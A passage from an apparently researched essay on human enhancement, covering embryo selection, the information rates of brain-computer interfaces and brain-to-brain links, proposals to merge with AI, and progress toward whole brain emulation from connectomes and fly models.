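In his Nautilus essay, Hsu expects people with better minds to invent better methods of machine learning, which would help geneticists find out how to produce still better minds. He thinks this matters because even very bright researchers struggle to understand how neural networks work.

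Others want smarter people to help make superhuman AI safe. Yudkowsky has come to believe that today's researchers are very unlikely to learn how to do this in time. He wants governments to stop the development of such AI, and he regards raising human intelligence as one of the few ways the problem might then be solved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, now promotes research into genetic methods for much the same reason. They think the problem may require ideas that no living person could have, and that a few exceptional researchers could determine whether it is solved.

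If a group's average IQ rises by 10 points and its spread stays the same, about seven times as many of its members will have an IQ above 145. But high test scores don't guarantee original ideas. Hsu himself says that high ability is necessary for success in science but far from sufficient.

Timing is the main difficulty. A child whose parents chose an embryo in 2026 would be about two years old in 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, and 18 in 2045, the date he gives for the Singularity. The child would then need several years of training before contributing to research. This is why Yudkowsky combines the proposal with a halt to AI development. Without a halt, embryo selection could help only if superhuman AI were several decades away.

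Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous GeneSmith and a co-author, proposed sending gene editors into the brain to change many variants at once. The gene editors would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. Many of the variants may also affect the brain only while it is forming, in which case editing them in an adult would be too late.

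Even if the timing worked, greater intelligence would not determine what people did with it. Hsu looks forward to enhanced people building more powerful machines, while Yudkowsky wants them to make such machines safe before anyone builds them. The same children could grow up to do either, and competition between companies or countries might well push them towards building the machines.

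## Brain-computer interfaces, 2006 to 2026

People who take a drug or inherit favourable genes still have to communicate through speech, writing and gesture. A brain-computer interface could bypass the mouth and hands, and some advocates hope it will let people keep up with AI. Nearly everyone with such an implant in the cortex is a patient who has lost the use of their hands or voice, and researchers run the trials to restore ordinary abilities. But they also measure how much a person can communicate through electrodes, which is evidence about whether healthy people would gain anything from a higher-bandwidth connection.

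### How spikes become text

Most of these implants record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move, neurons there still fire, even though the signal never reaches the muscles. Surgeons push an array of fine electrodes into the surface of the cortex, and each electrode picks up the pulses, or spikes, of a few nearby cells.

A computer counts the spikes in short intervals and passes the counts to a decoder, a program trained to match patterns of spikes to attempted movements. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and 30 times a second when the person tries to move right. In a twentieth of a second, it fires an average of 1 spike at rest and 1.5 during the attempt, a difference that chance variation easily hides. A hundred such neurons together average 100 spikes at rest and 150 during the attempt, with chance variation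 of only about 10 to 12 either way, so the decoder can tell the two apart. This is the main reason more electrodes help, but each added electrode helps less than the last, because halving the noise relative to the signal takes four times as many neurons.

Decoding speech takes two more steps. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses their signals to estimate how likely he is to be trying to make each English sound. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence, based on both these estimates and how likely words are to follow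 one another. If the sound estimates favour "pat" over "bat" by 60 to 40, but "bat" is fifty times more likely than "pat" after "he swung the", the combined odds are about 33 to 1 for "bat", so the system prints "bat".

The signals drift from day to day, so the program has to keep recalibrating in the background. Accuracy also varied with how tired the man was, how fast he tried to speak and what he was talking about. The language model corrects many errors but makes others harder to notice, because it turns unclear signals into fluent English. The man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but a listener would have trouble guessing which part was wrong.

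### Faster cursors, then speech

In 2006 BrainGate, a research group at American universities and hospitals, reported that Matthew Nagle, a man paralysed from the neck down by a stab wound, could move a computer cursor using 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. He used the cursor to open simulated emails and operate a television. This showed that the motor cortex still produced usable signals years after an injury, but cursor control fell far short of fluent communication.

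Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested three later BrainGate participants on a grid of 36 squares. A computer highlighted one square at a time, and the participant moved the cursor to it and selected it. For a grid of *N* squares, the formula for the rate is:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

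Each net selection on this grid counts for 5.1 bits. Net selections are correct selections minus mistakes, because each mistake must be undone, as with a backspace key. The three participants averaged 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second, and the fastest made one net selection every 1.4 seconds. Two of them had reached only 0.93 and 0.64 bits per second in an earlier study.

The fastest participant could also type 39 correct characters a minute, or about eight words. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so he was typing at about 0.65 bits per second. With the same implant, he scored 3.7 bits per second on a different task. Claims that one device is several times faster than another therefore mean little unless both were measured on the same task.

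Other methods were faster for text. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a 2024 review, describes a paralysed man who imagined writing letters with a pen. He reached 90 characters (18 words) a minute, with 94 per cent of characters correct. According to the review, letter shapes were easier to decode than cursor movements.

Decoding speech was faster still. In 2023 *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported on a person with ALS who communicated at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, although the decoder got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rate was 9.1 per cent. Another team reached 78 words a minute that year with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*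 gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for conversation.

| Method | People | Words a minute | Errors | Nearest able-bodied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with a cursor, 2017 | 3 | 3 to 8 | already subtracted | 36 (phone typing) |
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 1 | 18 | 6% of characters | 36 (phone typing) |
| Speech, 1,024 words, 2023 | 1 | 78 | about 25% of words | 160 (conversation) |
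| Speech, 125,000 words, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words | 160 (conversation) |
| Silent speech in tests, 125,000 words, 2026 | 1 | 50 | 3.5% of words | 160 (conversation) |

Speech implants have not become faster since 2023. The 2023 participant produced about 47 correct words a minute, and Card's participant produced about 48 in tests where he mouthed the words silently. Accuracy has improved greatly, from one wrong word in four to one in 28. When Card's participant tried to speak aloud, more than 99 per cent of the words were correct, but he slowed to 31 words a minute and found it more tiring.

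Card and colleagues also have by far the best evidence of everyday use. Over nearly two years the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up. Home use was less accurate than the tests, but he was saying whatever he liked, often at length, and for most of that time the system had an older decoder. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as entirely correct without repair and a further 26 per cent as mostly correct, and he repaired 13 per cent himself. His sentences were about eleven words long, so if errors fall at random, 53 per cent of sentences being entirely correct means that roughly 94 per cent of words were right.

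The strongest claim that implant users have matched healthy people is for pointing at a screen. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's own announcements, reports that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, slightly faster than the phone typists. In October 2026 the company claimed a new performance record, but The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* gives no figure for it. The company selected these results, and independent researchers still need to confirm them. If they are accurate, an implant can replace a mouse, which is a great help to people who cannot use one but gives others little reason to have brain surgery.

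### Vinge's 100 bits per second

In 1993, Vinge thought a link of 100 bits per second was feasible and regarded it as the easy case. Nobody has yet communicated through an implant that fast. Card's participant produced 56 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second if each letter carries one bit. Counting syllables, as Coupé and colleagues did for ordinary speech, would give about 9 bits per second. The best scores for cursor control are around 10 bits per second.

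Vinge was closer to the truth about how such a link would be used and how precisely surgeons would have to place it. He wanted it to help people who had to pick words from menus, and speech implants now do this well at a tenth of the rate he suggested. He also guessed that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Card's participant had electrodes only in the speech area, but he controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second by imagining hand movements, which is comparable to the results of people with electrodes in the hand area. However, the speech area seems to already contain some information about the hand, so this doesn't prove that a brain can learn to use electrodes placed anywhere.

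Animal tests have produced much higher data rates. In 2025 the American company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep. Its engineers played rapid sequences of tones and used activity in the auditory cortex to work out which tones the sheep had heard. This is a sensible way to test electrodes, because the engineers know exactly which signal should be there. But the sheep only had to hear the tones, whereas a person who wants to communicate has to decide what to say.

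Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much the hardware can record, how much a program can infer from the recording (such as which tone a sheep heard), and how much the person can select, confirm and express. A gain in one does not bring an equal gain in the next. A similar gap exists in flies, where one visual neuron can carry about a hundred times as much information about a moving scene as the 0.62 bits per second that researchers could find in the fly's steering.

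### Ten bits per second

The comparison with flies comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), in which Zheng and Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. They count how many outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist presses the keys.

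| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert typist copying English | 10 characters, at 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and identifying one of them takes about 65 yes-or-no answers. All the figures except the typist's come from record holders, so most people would be slower.

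The eye takes in far more than this. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one eye's 6 million colour-sensitive cells at about 1.6 gigabits per second, so the brain uses roughly one bit in a hundred million to decide what to do. They consider this ratio the main puzzle, since a single busy neuron can carry 10 bits per second. They have no accepted explanation for why so many neurons produce so little output, or why people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

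Zheng and Meister apply their estimate to Elon Musk, who has said that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's purpose is to fix it. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call people's feeling that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express the "Musk illusion". People perhaps feel this way because they could think any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake this for thinking them all.

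The sports give some support to the idea that slow fingers are not the limit. Champion cubers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but if their fingers were the limit, they would spend nearly all their time turning it. People memorising cards don't have to move until later, and their rates are hardly better than the typist's.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. At 160 words a minute and one bit per letter, English speech carries only 13 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites a separate estimate, also about 13, that counts words instead of sounds. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making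 Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found that people could handle only 3 to 4 bits per second when they had to select among uncertain signals. Even 50 bits per second is below Vinge's modest link and millions of times slower than a home internet connection.

### The replies

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published rebuttal by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. They accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system's neurons and, they argue, carries most of its information. For example, someone who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles before noticing anything.

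The rebuttal is probably right about movement, so some uses of an implant, such as controlling a robotic body, might benefit from far more than 10 bits per second. It supports Musk's argument much less, because he wanted to communicate thoughts, and it leaves the limit on those roughly unchanged.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an interest in high-capacity implants, replied differently in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that a slow message may still need a high-resolution recording, just as a speed camera has to take a sharp picture to read a number plate that holds only a few dozen bits. He also points out that people want more from their bodies than the completion of tasks. A paralysed man can use two words to ask a robot for a beer, but he might prefer to feel that he is lifting the glass himself. Both points are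 good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't imply that a healthy person would think faster with one.

The more serious weakness in the 10-bit estimate is that every measurement comes from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang allows that plans or meanings might flow faster inside the brain, and thinks only experiments can show how fast. He doubts that the difference is orders of magnitude, because brains evolved to control bodies and work on a similar timescale. The main brain rhythms have nearly the same frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, went further and told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit on conscious thought.

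If a faster stream does exist, a device that read it could pick up words that people prepare but decide not to say, and perhaps words they are only reading. Jiang therefore argues that decoded words count as communication only if the user selects or approves them. Word prediction can save effort, as it does on a phone. But adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so someone who checked every word before sending it could not go much faster than one and a half times the speed of conversation. People could send text faster than that only by letting a machine send words they had not checked.

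### Writing to the brain

The cochlear implant, the most successful device for writing to the nervous system, is much older than any of these devices. It turns sound into pulses on about 20 electrodes beside the auditory nerve. More than a million people have received one, and many learn over several months to follow ordinary speech, so they take in language about as fast as anyone else, but not faster.

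Restoring vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister noted in 2024 that all the patients who had received electrode arrays in the eye were still legally blind, and that the main companies had closed. A newer chip, PRIMA, has done better. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of 32 patients with age-related damage to the retina could read substantially more letters on an eye chart after a year. Zheng and Meister would prefer a camera and a computer that describe the scene aloud, because people extract so little information from what they see. This may well be more useful for finding a door, but it would be a poor substitute for seeing a relative's face.

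Other teams have stimulated the brain itself. In 2020 researchers in Houston traced shapes on the visual cortex by switching on electrodes one after another, much as someone might trace a letter on another person's palm. A blind volunteer could recognise up to 86 shapes a minute. If there were five shapes to choose from, that is about 3 bits per second, a tenth of the rate of reading. In 2021 a team in Pittsburgh stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand touched something. His typical time for moving an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, though an able-bodied person would need only a few seconds.

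These experiments restored simple sensations. The memory prosthesis that Hampson tested went a little further and helped patients store what they saw, but nobody has written a new fact or skill into a human brain. Jiang explains that writing a skill would be especially difficult. A pianist's ability depends on the size of their hands, the strength of their muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so the same pattern in another person's cortex would give the wrong instructions for that person's fingers. He thinks stimulation could speed up learning but expects people to go on practising.

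### From one brain to another

Experiments that link brains directly have transmitted information extremely slowly. In 2013 researchers at Duke University recorded from the brain of one rat as it chose between two levers, and stimulated a second rat's brain according to the first rat's choice. The second rat picked the matching lever about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By Shannon's formula for a noisy yes-or-no signal, that amounts to 0.06 bits per attempt.

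The following year a team led by Carles Grau sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" from India to France without surgery. The sender imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0, and electrodes on his scalp picked up the difference. In France a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head made him see a flash of light for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The four letters of a greeting made 20 bits, and the team sent each greeting seven times to guard against errors. At about two bits a minute, each word took over an hour.

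In 2019 a group at the University of Washington connected three people at a time. Two of them could see a falling block in a simple computer game and told the third, who could not, whether to rotate it. Each sender could send only a yes or no, by staring at one of two flickering lights, and the third person again received the answer as a flash or no flash. The groups got the block right in about 81 per cent of trials, and the receivers learned which of their two senders was more reliable.

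The participants in these experiments agreed on a code beforehand and then used their brains to send messages in it, very slowly and with much effort. None of the experiments transferred a thought in the sense that Vinge or Moravec had in mind.

Moravec's plan to share memories would require translating between different brains, and a result from Neuralink is slight evidence that this may be possible. According to The News International, Neuralink took a cursor decoder trained on one participant, kept 99 per cent of it unchanged and adapted it to another, where it worked better than his existing decoder. People's brains may therefore represent hand movements in fairly similar ways. Such similarity is less surprising for movements than it would be for memories, because people's pasts differ more than their arms do.

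### The plan to merge with AI

Musk helped to found Neuralink in 2016 so that people could live in symbiosis with AI. The case for merging usually runs like this:

1. AI will become much more capable than people.
2. People who cannot work closely with it will lose their influence over what happens.
3. Speech and typing are too slow for close work.
4. A fast link to the brain would solve this.

Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of OpenAI, gave another reason in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He argued that if people and machines both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to join them in one team. He thought the merge had already started, because phones and search engines influence what people do and think. He said it might continue through electrodes, or people might become close friends with a chatbot.

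Altman's version doesn't depend on the speed of the link, so Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't count against it. But joining two minds does not give them the same aims, just as a fast connection would not have made Good's American and Russian machines agree. A link that can write to the brain might make things worse, since whoever controlled the AI system could use the link to change what the person wanted.

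Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million, with OpenAI as a major investor. It hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules that interact with neurons, instead of implanting electrodes in brain tissue. Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, plans to deliver nanoparticles through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that Subsense has tested parts of this system in mice and showed visitors a non-working model of the cap. The company hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027, first for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy.

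| Company | Tested in people | Announced aim |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Cursor control, typing and a robotic arm, all for people with paralysis | Symbiosis with AI |
| Merge Labs | No device of its own when it launched | Connecting people with AI without electrodes in the brain |
| Subsense | Nothing yet | Treating brain disorders, then a consumer product |

Neuralink is well ahead of the other two. By November 2026 it had more than 30 participants and permission from American regulators for a "pivotal" trial, the kind companies usually need before they can sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will examine whether people with ALS can control digital devices and whether this makes them more independent. It will not test whether anyone thinks better or works more closely with AI.

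At the event where Subsense introduced him, Kurzweil said "we want to merge the smartphone with the brain", because external devices slow people down. Typing on a phone does slow people down, since they speak more than four times as fast, but they can already dictate to it. For input, an implant, like Vinge's optic-nerve link, would deliver a page faster than anyone could read it.

A faster link would probably save little time in putting questions to an AI system. Suppose someone spends 30 seconds deciding what to ask, 10 seconds dictating the question and 60 seconds reading the answer. An implant that made the dictation instantaneous would cut the exchange from 100 seconds to 90. An implant would help more in work that requires constant small adjustments, such as steering a machine or editing a drawing, where people know what they want and lose time carrying it out.

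The growing difference in speed between the user and the AI system would also limit the link. If the system thought a thousand times faster than its user, 10 bits per second would seem to it like one bit every 100 seconds. At Vinge's rate, each bit would still seem to take ten seconds. The system would have to do nearly everything on its own between instructions, so the user would be in much the same position as someone who uses an AI system today.

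However, people may not need a fast link to stay in charge. By Ashby's measure, choosing one plan from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no decisions, which a person could communicate in two seconds at 10 bits per second. Choosing the right plan is much slower because the person first has to understand what the plans would do, and no device tested so far speeds that up.

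## Copying brains into computers, 2005 to 2026

A whole brain emulation would replace the slow neurons that an implant leaves in place, and it could run as fast as its computer allowed. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out how researchers might make one. It draws on a 2007 workshop in Oxford whose participants included Hanson, Merkle and Leitl, who had all written about these ideas in the 1980s or 1990s.

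The work has three stages:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a powerful microscope.
2. Interpret the images. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves.
3. Run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

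Moravec had imagined a surgeon copying a living brain layer by layer. Preserved tissue is much easier to work with because nobody has to keep it alive, but it has no activity to record. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording activity in living brains as a main part of the method. The recordings help researchers set the model's parameters and check its behaviour.

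Sandberg and Bostrom, and later Cannon, thought engineers could do all this without understanding how the whole brain produces intelligence. The engineers would need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours. Allen and Greaves doubted that knowledge of those rules was growing fast enough.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom defined emulation using two rules that describe any changing system:

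next state = *f*(input, present state)

output = *g*(present state)

One system simulates another if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the other if its rule *f* is also the same, apart from how it labels the states. A printed table of sums can simulate a calculator, but only for the sums in the table. A working copy of the calculator's circuit emulates it, and so also gives the right answer to sums nobody has tried.

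Zanichelli and colleagues apply the distinction to a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would probably invent something if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not.

No copy could match a brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until the outcomes no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting an emulation if its errors were smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then differ from the original only as much as the original might have varied by chance.

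### How much detail a copy needs

An emulation has to leave something out, so it works only if a brain's fine details affect its larger behaviour in some simple way. Physicists can predict the output of a laser without following every atom in it, but they can't ignore the small swirls in turbulent water, because these keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains are more like lasers, and admitted that emulation would be infeasible if that assumption was wrong.

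They listed eleven levels of detail and estimated what a human brain running in real time would need at most of them. Five of these levels show the range. The first date for each is when $1 million would buy enough processing power if computing improved as fast as supercomputers had, and the second assumes the slower pace of ordinary computers.

| What the model includes | Memory (terabytes) | Operations a second | Earliest date, fast trend | Earliest date, slow trend |
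|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron and when it fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Positions of single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most people thought an emulation would need the detail in the second, third or fourth row. Two thought it might need the states of individual proteins, at least at first. Even across those three rows, the processing power required varies by a factor of ten million, so the date depends more on neuroscience than on chips.

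The fast trend was too optimistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but such machines typically cost about $600 million. AI chips are much cheaper per operation, though their arithmetic is less exact.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They also thought an attempt to emulate an invertebrate could begin immediately. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Researchers have since built models that reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but nobody has shown that any of them is a faithful emulation. Computing power has not been the obstacle for the worm, since a single modern graphics chip could easily run a model of it.

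### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The best-known attempt to simulate a brain, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005, before the roadmap. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started it with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to model a small column of rat cortex in detail, including the branches of each neuron, and then work up to larger brains. In a 2009 talk he said that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years.

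In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to lead, for a ten-year programme with a budget of about €1 billion. The project promised to simulate the human brain, which was supposed to help doctors understand brain diseases and engineers design better computers.

In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, and more than 800 people eventually signed it. Many of them thought a large simulation was premature because nobody had the measurements it needed. They also objected that the project's leaders had removed research on thinking and behaviour from its core, and that a few people had too much control over the money. A mediation panel agreed with much of this in 2015, and Henry Markram lost his leading role.

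The objection about measurements matters most for emulation. Suppose two neurons always fire together, and a third responds to them with a signal of 10 units. The strengths of the two connections could be 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 10. Every such pair fits the recordings, but the pairs predict different responses when the first two neurons fire separately. The only way to find out which pair is right is to silence one of those two neurons. A detailed brain model has a huge number of such unknowns, so it can match all the available data and still be wrong.

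In 2015, Markram's team published its main result, a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The researchers had measured only a few of these connections and used general rules to fill in the rest. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue. But it had no senses or body, so nobody could check whether it did what that piece of cortex does for a rat. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as the model.

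The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, a shared data platform, experimental computers and models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. One scientist reviewing a later paper called it a failed mega-project. That is fair by the standard of Markram's ten-year forecast but a little harsh on the rest of the work, since other laboratories still use the project's software to fit models of single neurons.

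### Mapping the connections

Mapping has made the most progress. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100. Most of the saving comes from AI programs that trace neurons through the images. These programs sometimes split one neuron or merge two, and people must correct the errors.

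At $100 per neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual costs could be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated. A trained worker needs about 40 hours to correct just the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron. In 2025 Google researchers reported that their system, PATHFINDER, made such corrections 84 times faster on good images. If that speedup held for every neuron, 40 hours of work would take about half an hour, and correcting a human brain at $10 an hour would still cost over $400 billion.

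The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, from a patient's temporal lobe. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the first published version included only 104 fully checked neurons out of about 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a large part of all the digital storage in the world. Compression might reduce this to about 20 exabytes, and the main obstacle to storing that much is cost.

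Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but very little about its chemistry, which affects how strongly one cell influences the next. A newer method, expansion microscopy, may help. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it until individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can label particular proteins at the same time.

### Recording the activity

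Recording brain activity is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while capturing every spike. The closest attempts have covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.

Most of these recordings use cells that glow when their calcium level rises, as it does when they fire. A microscope typically photographs them between 1 and 30 times a second, so it can't separate the spikes of a cell that fires 100 times a second. Electrodes are fast enough but reach far fewer cells. Researchers can now follow the glow of about a million neurons in mice, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. One advanced probe has recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in human patients.

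Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible. They propose studying small animals whose neurons researchers can record and then map, to find rules for predicting a cell's behaviour from its structure. Researchers could then use those rules to estimate the values they can't measure in a human brain.

There is some evidence that this could work. In slices of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But rules learned from a fish or a fly may not apply to people, and it would be hard to check without complete recordings from human brains.

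### What the fly models show

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It is the best test so far of how much wiring alone can explain.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to model nearly the whole fly brain in 2024. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total, which fades over time, passes a threshold. The researchers took the connections from the map and used predictions of each neuron's chemical signals to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that moves the fly's mouthparts.

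Of 164 predictions from the model, such as which neurons a fly needs for feeding, 91 per cent matched experimental results. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. However, the main tests concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons also don't fire unless someone stimulates them, and they can't learn.

Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They trained the model to detect movement in film clips but kept the real wiring fixed. The model developed many of the responses that biologists had measured in real flies, and it depended heavily on having the right connections.

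To measure how strongly the fly's neurons affect one another, researchers would have to stimulate or silence them. Testing every pair among 140,000 neurons would take nearly 20 billion experiments. The connectome cuts this to about two million, because only one pair in 10,000 is directly connected.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, with a flickering digital brain shown beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that "the Singularity has belonged exclusively to artificial minds, until now."

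The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains what the company had done. It connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built, and ran the two in a loop:

1. The virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, which activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few neurons that the company had picked by hand and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom".
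4. The body carries out the command, and the loop starts again.

The body's software could already make it walk and groom. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. The company admitted many of these limits in a blog post and described the flickering visual activity as "somewhat decorative".

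Researchers at the University of Washington replied with a partly joking preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The trained network could apparently make up for the wrong brain, so good walking was no evidence that the brain model was right.

The preprint's reviewers mostly accepted this argument but wanted better tests. One suggested shuffling the worm's connections, or replacing them with random ones, to see whether the fly still walked. Another pointed out that a worm's neurons can produce rhythms that may help with walking, so the worm brain may have been partly relevant.

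The sphinx also weakens a proposal by Zador and colleagues to test virtual animals mainly by whether they behave like real ones. Such a test would have to include situations the model wasn't trained for. Comparing the activity of the model's neurons with real recordings would also help. One existing test for zebrafish does this by measuring how well models predict 30 seconds of neural activity from the previous 10 seconds.

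Andregg told The Verge that he did not think of uploading as all or nothing. But on that view, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of its advisers, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests. Eon's demonstration was a useful piece of engineering, but Shiu's experiments are much better evidence about what a connectome can do. (Shiu owns shares in Eon and was also one of the authors of the 2025 review.)

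### How fast the simulations run

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the best evidence on how fast an emulation would run comes from simulations of large networks. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons. The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the computer and the software, and did not expect to learn anything about the brain. According to OIST, one of the partners, the simulation had 6 per cent more neurons and 16 per cent more synapses than the previous record.

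Two later simulations reached human scale. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues used the same computer to model the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. Wenlian Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors to model 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. They used brain scans to estimate only how many connections ran between blocks of tissue 3 millimetres wide, so the model doesn't reproduce the connections of any actual person.

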